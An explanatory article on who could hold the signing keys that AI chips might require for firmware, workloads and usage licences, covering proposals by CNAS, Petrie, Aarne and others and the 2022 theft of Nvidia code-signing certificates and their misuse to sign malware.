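# Signing Authorities for AI Chip Code and the Risk of Key Theft or Coercion

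## What would a signing authority for AI chips do?

A signing authority is an organisation whose digital signature a device requires before it accepts a piece of code, a licence or a rule. Apple is the signing authority for the iPhone, where hardware components block applications that Apple has not authorised. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives this example and recommends developing similar components for AI chips.

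Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many small calculations at once and which companies install by the thousand in data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip as a promising place to enforce rules on AI, because only a few firms design and make these chips and nobody can copy a chip the way one copies software or data. Some proposals would have the chip check for an approved signature before it does any work. Whoever holds the signing key would then decide what the chips may do, and anyone who steals the key, or can give orders to its holder, would gain the same power.

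None of these proposals is in general use, so much of the evidence about how they might fail comes from other signing systems, such as those for phones, drivers and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip).

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key, or signing key, secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone may have the public key and use it to check those signatures. Before signing a file, the owner runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short number called its fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint.

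A toy version of RSA, a signature method from the 1970s that is still widely used, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign a program whose fingerprint is 4, the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A device with the public key raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the program's fingerprint, so the device accepts the program. If somebody alters the program so that its fingerprint becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4, and the device rejects the program.

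Anyone who has the number 7 can sign the altered program too. Five to the 7th power is 78,125, which leaves 14 when divided by 33, and 14 to the 3rd power is 2,744, which leaves 5, so the check passes. It passes whether the signer is the rightful owner or a thief, and whether they sign willingly or under orders. In this toy version anybody could work out the 7, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which nobody knows how to factor in a useful time on existing computers.

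The device also needs the right public key, and certificates supply it. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named party, usually with an expiry date. Certificates form a chain that starts with a root key, whose public half (or a fingerprint of it) the manufacturer builds into the device. The owner of the root key uses it rarely, to sign certificates for the working keys that are used for daily signing. When a working key expires, the owner certifies another one, and the devices need no change. But anyone with the root private key can certify as many new working keys as they like.

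Organisations usually keep valuable private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that takes in a fingerprint and returns a signature without releasing the key. This makes the key hard to steal, but it helps much less against someone who has gained operator access, since the HSM will sign whatever an authorised operator submits.

A GPU may have its own private key, separate from the signing authority's. NVIDIA fuses one into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. The GPU uses this key to sign reports about its own condition, a procedure called attestation. A thief who extracted the key could impersonate that one GPU. The signing authority uses its key to sign code, and every chip checks that signature.

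### What data-centre GPUs check today

NVIDIA already acts as a signing authority for firmware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a GPU of either generation runs only NVIDIA-signed firmware when it starts up, and that the hardware then prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. The check relies on a root of trust, a part of the chip that the rest of the system relies on without checking because nobody can alter it. Each layer of software verifies the one above. Red Hat (2026), which sells a version of Linux, places the firmware check before the operating system can communicate with the GPU. It treats the check as one element of confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data from the operator of the machine. In May 2026, this mode covered Hopper and Blackwell, with the newer Rubin generation to follow.

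A different authority signs the driver, the software on the host computer that passes work to the GPU. The operating system checks the driver's signature against certificates stored on the computer. On Google's cloud, a setting called Secure Boot lets the machine load only GPU drivers signed by the supplier of the Linux version, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*.

When NVIDIA announced that Red Hat would sign NVIDIA's open-source driver for Red Hat's Linux, it also showed what happens to an older driver that NVIDIA had signed itself. The package installs without any warning, but after a restart the GPU is unavailable and the system reports "Key was rejected by service". Although NVIDIA made the GPU and wrote the driver, the computer rejects the driver because its chain of trust includes Red Hat's key but not NVIDIA's.

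The computer's owner can fix this by enrolling NVIDIA's key, so the owner ultimately decides whose driver signatures count. The owner has no such choice for firmware, because the check starts from a key in the silicon. An authority that governs AI chips would need an arrangement like the one for firmware. Ordinary chip security protects users from outsiders, but as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a chip that enforces rules has to withstand its own users, who may have physical access to it.

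Signing stops at the driver. The programs that do the computing above it are called GPU kernels, which are unrelated to an operating system's kernel, and a workload such as training a language model uses a great many of them. NVIDIA does not sign its customers' kernels. In confidential mode the GPU must first pass attestation, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that users' existing kernels should then run without changes. They describe no step in which anyone approves a kernel. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, July 2026), a paper written mostly by NVIDIA employees, states that the GPU runtime, the software that launches kernels, does not verify that the kernel it sends is the intended one.

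### Four powers that a key can confer

NVIDIA's firmware key gives its holder one kind of control over a chip after the sale, and the governance proposals would add others. A signature can approve a program, approve a chip for a certain amount of work, approve new firmware or rules, or order a chip to stop, so what a thief would gain depends on which key is stolen.

The holder of a workload-signing key approves a program by signing it, and the chip runs only code signed with that key. This lets the holder block a use before it begins, but someone who stole the key could get a forbidden program past the check. Approval also does not limit how much a program is used. The same signed program can run once on a single chip or for a year on a hundred thousand.

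Approving a chip for an amount of work takes the form of a chip licence, a signed digital permit. (It has nothing to do with the export licence that a government grants for a shipment.) O'Gara and colleagues describe a version that needs no network connection:

- The provider signs a licence that names one chip by its built-in device number, gives the licence a serial number and states an allowance of work.
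- The chip checks the signature against the provider's public key, which it holds in memory that nobody can modify.
- A meter on the chip counts the work. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or shuts off until the operator loads another licence.

The device number stops an operator from spreading one licence over many chips, and the rising serial number stops them from reusing an old one. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data transfers or energy. James Petrie, whose design this scheme draws on, favours clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because they are fairly easy to track and hard to falsify. A hypothetical licence for 4.4 million billion cycles would last about thirty days on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Smaller allowances give the provider tighter control because the operator must renew more often. Intel already sells a similar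 product, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions.

A chip licence does not limit which programs the chip runs. A thief with the licence key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely, but would still need to obtain the chips.

The power to approve firmware or rules is broader, because firmware carries out the other checks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary draft for laboratories that expect attacks from the most capable states. It warns that an attacker who can modify firmware can disable a chip's memory isolation, attestation and encryption. In a governance scheme, the attacker could also remove the licence meter or the signature check on programs. A narrower power would cover only settings. For example, CNAS describes a cap on fast communication between chips that would keep a buyer from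 joining them into a cluster big enough to train a leading model. The exporter could update the cap's numerical limits after the sale. Whoever can sign the update can remove the cap on chips already abroad, or lower it until a customer's cluster is useless.

The authority can stop a chip in two ways. It can send a signed message that shuts the chip down, but an owner who expects the message can block it by unplugging the network cable. Alternatively, the chip can run only while it has a current licence, and the authority can decline to issue the next one. This works without contacting the chip, but only takes effect when the current licence expires. According to CNAS, some chip firms already offer operating licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely. A thief with the key for signing stop orders could shut down other people's chips, perhaps a whole data centre at once, but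 would gain no computing power, so the key would interest a saboteur or a hostile state more than a smuggler.

A designer can give each power its own key and holder. This separation protects least against misuse of the firmware key, because new firmware could leave out the checks that the other three powers depend on.

### One kernel, from submission to execution

The scheme that follows is imaginary, but it uses a real kernel called vecAdd, the worked example in NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*. The kernel adds two lists of numbers, position by position, and writes the sums into a third list.

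The developer writes vecAdd in NVIDIA's extension of C++ and compiles it. The compiler produces PTX, an intermediate code that NVIDIA's driver can translate for many kinds of GPU, and then binaries in the instructions of particular GPUs. NVIDIA's illustration of a finished application contains PTX alongside binaries for three chip versions. The authority must choose which to sign. If it signs the PTX, the driver on the owner's computer still translates it, and the chip receives a binary that nobody has signed. If it signs the binaries, the chip can check exactly what it will run, but each new generation of GPU needs a new round of signatures, and developers can no longer rely on PTX to run an application compiled in 2018 on a GPU from 2025. In this example, the authority signs binaries. The developer submits them with the source code and signs the submission with their own private key to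 prove where it came from.

A person then decides whether to sign the code, though software may screen it first using rules that people wrote. The reviewer can learn little from vecAdd. Weather models, video games and language models all add lists of numbers, and the calling program sets the length of the lists when it launches the kernel. The reviewer can confirm that the binary matches the source and only adds, but can't determine the purpose or scale of the computation, which are what governments worry about in a large training run. An authority that cared about them would have to examine the whole application or use chip licences to limit the amount of computation.

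If the reviewer approves, an operator submits the binary's fingerprint to the authority's HSM, which uses the working private key to produce a signature. The whole scheme depends on keeping that key secret. Someone must also authorise the HSM to sign, and that person sees only the fingerprint, a short number. If an intruder has swapped the fingerprint between the reviewer and the HSM, the authority will issue a valid signature for a program that nobody reviewed, even though the key was never stolen.

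The authority returns the signature along with the certificate for its working key. Neither needs to be kept secret, so the developer can publish both or carry them on a memory stick into a data centre with no internet connection.

When an application asks the GPU to load vecAdd, the chip's firmware checks the certificate against the root public key in the silicon. It then uses the working public key from the certificate to check the signature, and compares the result with the fingerprint of the binary. Every number in this step is public, so an owner who extracted every key the check uses from the chip still could not sign anything. The owner might instead attack the check, for example by replacing the stored public key with their own, which is why O'Gara and colleagues want that key in tamper-resistant memory. If the fingerprints match, the kernel runs. Otherwise, the chip returns an error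 and the application stops. No person takes part at this stage, so nobody can overrule a mistaken refusal, and a program that the authority signed by mistake runs like any other.

Programmers can express the same mathematics in endlessly many programs, so an authority would have to sign very often or very broadly. Even a trivial change to vecAdd can produce a different binary, which would need its own signature. Specialised compilers such as OpenAI's Triton generate kernels automatically, and some developers write PTX by hand for speed. NVIDIA's *NVRTC* guide documents a tool that lets a running program compile kernel source from text and load the result, so some kernels do not exist until moments before they run.

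An authority that signs often would have to automate, replacing the reviewer's decision with a rule and leaving the HSM to answer requests around the clock. An authority that signs broadly could approve an entire library, or give an AI company a certificate to sign its own kernels. With a certificate, reviewers would judge the company rather than each kernel, and the company's key would become worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues warn that approving small pieces one by one allows composition attacks, in which a compromised host computer runs individually approved operations in an order that leaks confidential data. They suggest that firmware check the sequence of operations, or that operators allow only large kernels that fuse many operations and have been verified as a whole.

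### Does anyone require signed AI workloads?

As of 4 December 2026, no publicly known law or vendor policy requires AI workloads in general to carry an outside authority's signature. A classified programme or private contract could contain such a rule.

The closest published text is version 0.1 of the SL5 draft, which the non-profit SL5 Task Force issued in March 2026. SL5 is short for Security Level 5, which is meant to thwart the top-priority operations of the world's most cyber-capable institutions. The draft sets rules for "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems with direct access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI chips in these enclaves would accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. They would also verify a signature on all other code before running it, including operator binaries, the small programs that make up a workload. This is technically close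 to the check that vecAdd went through. The politics are different because a laboratory would adopt the rule voluntarily, to protect its own models, and would control the approval of its own code. Its staff would test the code and could sign a program that the chip had rejected.

Thiergart and colleagues argue that existing chips do not yet meet even that standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, they write, code verification depends on a protected part of the host computer's processor rather than on the GPU itself, and commercial vendors do not aim to defend against physical attacks. A laboratory can partly compensate with guards and locked rooms, but an outside authority could not, because it would need to keep the chip's owner away from the chip.

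## Who has been proposed as the holder of the keys?

A laboratory that follows the SL5 draft would approve its own code and need no outside signer. Most proposals that involve an outsider concern chip licences, and they describe what the outsider would sign in much more detail than who it should be. Four candidates come up: the company that sells the chip, one government (in practice the state that exports it), a group of governments or an international body, and the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues say that issuing licences is mainly a policy question. They suggest that engineers design systems in which several parties could provide licences, to give policymakers more options.

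### What the key holder would sign

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the chip licence on which O'Gara and colleagues based theirs. Petrie wanted the simplest scheme that a vendor could add to existing chips through a firmware update, perhaps within a year.

The chip looks for a licence at startup and whenever the previous one runs out. It checks the signature and device number, and rejects any licence with an unreasonable allowance, such as a negative one, or with a licence number that is not higher than those it has already used.

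If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and starts work. If no licence passes, it reports an error and does not compute.

Suppose a chip has just used licence 41. It will accept licence 42 once and reject a second copy. If the operator loads licence 45 next, the chip will then reject licences 43 and 44. These checks don't hinder someone who has stolen the regulator's private key, because the owner can read the device number off the chip and the thief can choose any licence number higher than the last one used.

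The chip's memory limits how tightly a regulator can control it. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses, which a chip can burn but nobody can restore, and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with a hundred spare fuses would need licences lasting about eighteen days each to run for five years. Owners could also save up licences and keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing them. Before issuing more licences, regulators could demand proof, signed by the chip, that the owner has used the old ones.

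*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design that replaces the licence number with a random one. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each controlling an essential function. A block generates a random number, the owner passes it to the signer, and the signer returns a licence valid only for that number. Owners cannot stockpile these licences, because nobody can sign a number that the chip has not yet generated.

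The signer would have to produce far more signatures, though. In one calculation Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. At that rate, the private key would have to be kept in machines that answer outside requests around the clock, whereas an organisation that signs a few large batches of licences a year could keep its key in a vault with no network connection.

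### The chip vendor

The vendor would be the easiest choice to implement. It already signs firmware, runs servers that could distribute licences, and can keep a record of each chip's public key. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, comes closest to supporting this choice. The report describes a security module on the chip that requires a periodically renewed key from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)", much like a software product key. It doesn't choose between the two, and none of its six recommendations to US policymakers assigns the key to anyone.

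To issue licences, a vendor would only need to know which chip a customer has and whether that customer is entitled to use it, but it may want to know more. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms of service. A vendor that could monitor and restrict such uses could keep its cheaper products out of the data-centre market. Customers therefore have reason to worry about who controls the mechanism, since vendors have their own reason to build it.

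Petrie worries instead that a vendor would approve too much. He leaves the choice of regulator open but writes that it should probably not be a chip manufacturer, which might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. He would have the regulator approve and sign the licence, and the vendor deliver it from existing servers. The regulator would then need little infrastructure, and the vendor could not approve a licence by accident.

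Even under this division, the vendor could override the regulator. In Petrie's firmware design, the vendor signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key, so the vendor could issue an update with a different key. So could a thief with the vendor's firmware key, or an employee who slipped a back door into an official release. The off-switch design prevents this by hardwiring the public key into the circuits, where updates cannot change it. Someone would still have to check that the factory had built in the right key. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes.

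### Microsoft and Apple as private signers

Microsoft and Apple already decide which code runs on other people's machines. Since 2016, Windows 10 and its successors have generally loaded new drivers only if Microsoft has signed them, with exceptions for some older drivers and computers. A hardware company proves its identity with a certificate from a commercial issuer, then submits the compiled driver with either the results of Microsoft's tests or a declaration that the driver meets the requirements. Microsoft learns who wrote the driver and can scan it for malware, but it doesn't need the source code or learn what people do with the hardware.

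Microsoft also signs the software that starts a computer. Most PCs leave the factory with Microsoft's public keys installed, so the makers of Linux, a competitor to Windows, need Microsoft's signature if they want their systems to start on those machines without changes to the settings. They submit a small program called a shim for Microsoft to sign. The shim then checks the rest of the system against the Linux maker's own key, so Microsoft doesn't have to approve every new version of Linux. On most PCs the owner can also turn the check off or install other keys, which removes much of Microsoft's leverage. If owners could do the same on a governed AI chip, they could switch off the governance.

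Apple has a firmer hold on the iPhone, and it used that control against Facebook in January 2019. Apple had given Facebook an enterprise certificate, which lets a company sign apps for its own employees without Apple's review. The news site TechCrunch reported that Facebook had used the certificate to distribute a research app to the public, and that it paid people, including teenagers, up to $20 a month for access to their phones' internet traffic. Apple had forbidden distributing apps to the public this way, and it withdrew the certificate on 30 January.

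The research app stopped working, and so did the other iPhone apps that Facebook had signed with the same certificate. Employees lost test versions of Instagram and Messenger, along with the apps they used to look up shuttle buses and lunch menus. Facebook's public apps kept running because they came through the App Store. Apple restored the company's access the next day.

Apple had good grounds, since Facebook had broken the terms and put users' privacy at risk. But Apple acted on its own reading of a contract, without a court or regulator, and the penalty also affected apps that nobody objected to. A chip vendor that let an AI company sign its own kernels under a certificate would have the same remedy. Withdrawing the certificate would stop the forbidden workload, but also everything else the company had signed, which might include a service with millions of users.

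### The exporting government

The state that exports the chips has the clearest use for a licence key. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls alone do not let a government verify who uses a chip after the sale, or for what. With licences, a smuggled chip would work until its allowance ran out, and the smuggler would then have to lie to the regulator to get another. Petrie adds that if inspectors found chips missing from a data centre, the regulator could stop issuing licences for those chips alone. If a new AI system turned out to be very dangerous, the regulator could delay licences for everyone.

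The vendor could gain from this too, because a government that can switch chips off may allow sales it would otherwise forbid. In their 2024 report on hardware mechanisms, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, looked for ways to exempt advanced chips from export restrictions. According to Ansari, a GPU under their version of licensing falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. CNAS proposes that the US Department of Commerce promise chip firms better access to foreign markets if they build in the necessary security. In the short term, CNAS would use firmware updates to add a basic licence, tied to the terms of the export licence, to chips bound for places where diversion is likely.

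rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* likewise includes offline licensing as a way to enforce restrictions on who may use a chip and where. In Congress, Representative Bill Foster has planned a bill on chip licensing, while the Chip Security Act deals with checking where chips are.

A government could run such a scheme without inspecting anyone's programs. In the simplest version, Petrie writes, owners could email their device numbers to the regulator. The application form could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. The answers would make licences more useful against smuggling, and would also give one state a register of the world's large AI installations. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators who know too much about chip use, and have too much power to restrict it, could hinder legitimate business or infringe on personal freedoms.

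Someone would also have to check the answers about where chips are and who has them. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, this could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, the US export-control agency), the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. No accreditation system exists yet. Checking is separate from signing, so a company could check the answers while the government holds the key.

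In its later working paper, CNAS cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency presented the chip as a security improvement, but it contained a back door that let officials read private data. The comparison is limited, because a licence key would not give its holder access to data. Foreign buyers have reason to worry instead that another state could shut down their data centres by not issuing new licences. Ansari considers this a bigger obstacle to remote disabling than any technical problem, because many states would refuse to accept a single point of geopolitical leverage.

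The signer could also be the government of the country where the chip operates. Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention this option in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, but note that it would give the government substantially more power over individual users, which it might abuse. They suggest region locking as a milder alternative, in which the chip would lock down unless it could verify that it was close enough to an approved server. Whoever ran the servers could decide where chips work, but couldn't block one owner's chips while allowing others in the same place.

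### Several governments or an international body

Aarne and Petrie go furthest in working out how rival states might share control. They describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a separate processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and enforces agreed rules. An international body would set the standard for these devices, oversee their production and keep a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, but it would not necessarily sign anything. In their basic scheme, "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would hold the keys, and the manufacturer would load each approver's public key during assembly.

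An approver's power depends on what happens when it refuses to sign. For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. A chip would then stop only if all of them refused, so no state could shut down another's data centres alone. For changes to the rules, they prefer that every approver sign, so a single state could block a new restriction. They also consider giving each bloc a licence key that the other bloc's chips need, which would let each side disable much of the other's computing power. They don't expect states to do this regularly, but the threat would help a state that was falling behind to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology.

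If updates needed unanimous approval, a disagreement among the approvers could stop every chip. Each update would expire after, say, three months so that owners had to install new rules, and a chip with expired rules would lock down. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. But if one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to tighter rules in public and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's private key inside a flexHEG processor, which would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research.

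States could vote instead, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that the strongest states would accept being outvoted. A majority could, for example, slow down a type of chip that only one country used much. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Smaller states might have to share a veto, and would have less reason to join.

In principle the approvers would need to know very little about anyone's work, because the chips would apply the rules themselves and report nothing. Aarne and Petrie don't think this would fully succeed, because whether a computation is harmful often depends on how someone uses the result, which a chip cannot detect. They expect states to supplement the rules with shared safety tests for powerful models and some inspections.

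Ansari describes proposals under which a large training run could start only after every party had signed for it, like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Ansari rates this kind of control as speculative, the lowest of four grades of feasibility, and reports that no prototype exists. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, or what should happen if one doesn't respond.

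Petrie's two designs only outline who would hold the keys. In the firmware paper, he suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, sign each licence to protect against a leaked key. In the off-switch paper, he treats the choice of signer as out of scope, though a footnote mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. He also lists precautions for any signer: several independent parties should have to cooperate to use the key, hardware security modules should hold it, and different batches of chips should depend on different keys.

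He also notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of a key, the chips would stop permanently. He therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup must also be guarded against theft.

### The chip's owner

If the owner of the chips holds the keys, no outsider can turn the chips off or needs to learn anything about the owner's work. The SL5 draft supports this arrangement because a laboratory that signs its own code can keep a thief's program off its chips. The arrangement does not protect against the owner, who can sign anything.

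Some proposals would leave control with the owner and give outsiders a reliable view of what the chips do. Aarne and Petrie describe international agreements in which states would add flexHEG devices to their chips and use them to prove that they were following the agreed rules. The devices would not block anything, but a state that broke the rules or refused to provide proof would face retaliation by other means.

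*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check compliance. Only one uses security features inside the chip, for example to log traces of its activity for confidential analysis. Two use devices attached from outside, such as power meters or taps on the network between chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. A verifier could do all of this without holding a key that the chips need to run. The paper urges caution about any mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggests that several parties should have to approve each enforcement action.

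A licence signer can work with device numbers alone, but a verifier without a veto would have to establish which models, data and code the owner used, and then test them. Baker and colleagues want technology to do this without exposing the owner's secrets. Much of it does not exist yet, and they expect that states could get around the technical checks until research advances substantially.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival states would keep to an agreement. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each state, and losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A state that breaks the agreement first can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × p, where p is its chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. This is better than cooperating only if p is above about 0.74. If the other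 side notices quickly and responds at once, p should stay near 0.5, and breaking the agreement is worth about 0.68.

Locks on the chips could raise p. A state that had secretly learned to defeat them could race ahead while its rival's chips still enforced the rules, and it could refuse to sign any update that would release the rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, if the verification works.

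The result depends on the numbers chosen. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a side does better by breaking the agreement once p exceeds 0.56. Verification also leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could use for forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. Locks would be the better choice if a state could gain a decisive advantage before anyone had time to respond. With near-real-time verification, the state might have to do this within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

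## What happened when Nvidia's signing certificates were stolen in 2022?

Any signing authority would have to keep its private key secret for as long as devices trust it. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and copied two of its private keys. Nvidia had used them to sign Windows software rather than GPU firmware, so the theft did not let anyone load new code onto an AI chip. But Windows computers accepted code signed with the stolen keys, and Microsoft took four years to withdraw its default trust in the kind of certificate involved.

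### The theft and the demands

Nvidia discovered the intrusion on 23 February. In a 1 March statement in its *Security Notice* (2022), the company confirmed that the attacker had taken employee passwords and some proprietary information and had begun leaking them. Nvidia said it had found no ransomware on its network, and that it had called in outside experts, informed the police and made every employee change their password.

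Lapsus$ had already claimed the attack, on a date that press accounts put between 24 and 27 February. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), the group claimed to have had administrative access for about a week and to have stolen one terabyte of data. The data supposedly included hardware schematics, driver source code, firmware and "everything about Falcon", a security technology built into Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia did not confirm the amount. Lapsus$ published a first batch of about 20 gigabytes, which unpacked into more than 400,000 files, mostly source code, according to AleksandarK's TechPowerUp post *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code*.

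The group also claimed that Nvidia had hacked it in return, using the company's own remote-access system to reach one of the group's machines and encrypt the stolen data, according to IT Pro's *Hacking group leaks Nvidia data following alleged ransomware attack*. Nvidia told IT Pro only that it was investigating an incident. If the story is true, the counterattack would have failed because Lapsus$ had a backup.

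Lapsus$ wanted Nvidia to remove Lite Hash Rate, a limiter that detected when a gaming GPU was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it down. Nvidia had added it because miners were buying up gaming GPUs. Venafi, a certificate-management company, quoted a first demand that Nvidia send out a firmware update to remove the limiter. Threatpost (2022) reported that Lapsus$ also wanted $1 million and a percentage of an unspecified fee for a way around it. On 1 March the group added a demand that Nvidia make its Windows, macOS and Linux drivers open source forever, and gave it until Friday 4 March. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets* reported that Lapsus$ had released nothing further from Nvidia as of Saturday afternoon.

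Lapsus$ did not mention signing keys in any of these demands and may simply have copied them along with everything else. Anyone who downloaded the leaked files then had the keys too.

### Malware with Nvidia's signature

On 3 March the security researcher Bill Demirkapi pointed out that the leak had compromised two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. The leak included the matching private keys, which let anyone who obtained them sign new programs in Nvidia's name.

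Malware signed with the stolen certificates first appeared one day after the leak, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022). Researchers searched VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files for malware, and found copies of Mimikatz, Cobalt Strike and Quasar RAT with Nvidia's signature. A report by Lawrence Abrams, quoted in Dissent's *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (2022), also mentioned backdoors. The first malware found used the older certificate, which had expired in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*.

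The signature mattered most on drivers. Windows will run an ordinary program without any signature, though it shows more warnings, so Nvidia's name mainly made a malicious program look respectable. But by default Windows won't install a driver without a trusted signature, because a driver runs with the highest privileges and can switch off security products. At least one of the files on VirusTotal was a Windows driver.

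The signed files on VirusTotal do not establish how much harm followed, because anyone can upload a file there, including a researcher testing whether the stolen keys work. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022) described criminals as already using the certificates to spread malware, but named no victim.

### Why expired certificates still worked

The stolen certificates had already expired. Nvidia said in an update of 8 March that one ran from 1 September 2011 to 1 September 2014 and the other from 27 July 2015 to 26 July 2018. Threatpost and ThreatDown called them expired, while TechTarget called them valid, which was accurate only in the sense that Windows would still accept a driver signed with them.

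A certificate's expiry is supposed to prevent new signatures without invalidating old ones. When a publisher signs a program, it can attach a timestamp, which is a third party's record of when the program was signed. A computer can then still accept a program signed in 2013 with a certificate that expired in 2014. A driver signed with the stolen keys in March 2022 could not have had a genuine timestamp from before the expiry date. ThreatDown explained that Windows with Secure Boot normally required a timestamp but made an exception for certificates created before 29 July 2015.

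Microsoft's documentation confirms the date. Before Microsoft began to insist on its own signature in 2016, with version 1607 of Windows 10, publishers could sign drivers themselves with certificates from commercial issuers that Microsoft had endorsed, an arrangement called cross-signing. Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* allows a cross-signed driver to load if any one of three conditions holds:

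- The owner upgraded the PC to version 1607 from an earlier version of Windows.
- Secure Boot is off.
- The publisher's certificate dates from before 29 July 2015 and comes from a supported issuer.

Both Nvidia certificates met the last condition, the newer one by two days. A driver signed with either key could therefore load on a new PC with Secure Boot on. This contradicts the early trade report, which limited the danger to older Windows systems and said that newer versions required drivers to carry an extended validation certificate, which publishers get only after stricter identity checks. Microsoft (2016) had explained that publishers needed such a certificate to register with its signing portal, but that Windows itself did not require one.

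Microsoft said it made the exception for backward compatibility. Many people own a printer or network card whose maker will never submit the old driver for a new signature, and without the exception the device might not have worked after a fresh installation of Windows. But the rule depended on the age of the certificate rather than the driver, so although it was meant for drivers from 2012, it also admitted drivers from 2022. To tell them apart, Microsoft would have needed either a trustworthy timestamp on every old driver or a list of the old drivers worth keeping.

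When Microsoft announced central signing for Windows 10, it mentioned the risk that driver publishers would lose their keys or have them stolen (Microsoft, 2015). Central signing removed that risk for new drivers but concentrated trust in Microsoft's own keys. Thousands of publishers still had their old keys, which the new rules did not require them to destroy.

### What Nvidia, Microsoft and defenders did

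In its 8 March update, Nvidia recommended against trusting any certificate past its expiry date. This advice was sound but hard for most customers to follow, because Windows controlled which certificates their computers trusted.

Organisations with their own security staff could do more. On 3 March, David Weston, who ran operating-system security at Microsoft, suggested that administrators use Windows Defender Application Control, which restricts the code a computer loads, to block drivers with Nvidia's signature or allow only particular versions. The researchers Florian Roth and Mehmet Ergene published search rules for finding files signed with the stolen keys. The certificates' expiry dates helped, since Nvidia had no reason to sign anything new with a certificate from 2011. Antivirus programs could still recognise known malware whatever its signature.

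Mike Parkin, an engineer at the security firm Vulcan Cyber, objected that Weston's solution was of little use to ordinary Windows users, who lack the technical knowledge to write such a policy. He told Threatpost that Microsoft should stop accepting the expired certificates.

Microsoft had reason to hesitate before revoking the stolen certificates, because Nvidia had signed its own drivers with the same keys. Computers that rejected the certificates might also have rejected those drivers, leaving people with older graphics cards without a working display driver. Vumetric's *How Microsoft blocks vulnerable and malicious drivers in Defender* (2022) quotes a Microsoft speaker on a recent leak from an unnamed "giant vendor", very probably Nvidia: "If we revoke that, everyone's devices may stop working." The speaker preferred to block particular bad drivers with a blocklist while Microsoft worked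 towards revocation. Microsoft (2021) had described such a blocklist before the theft. A blocklist can stop a bad driver that defenders have a copy of, but the holder of a stolen key can then sign another one.

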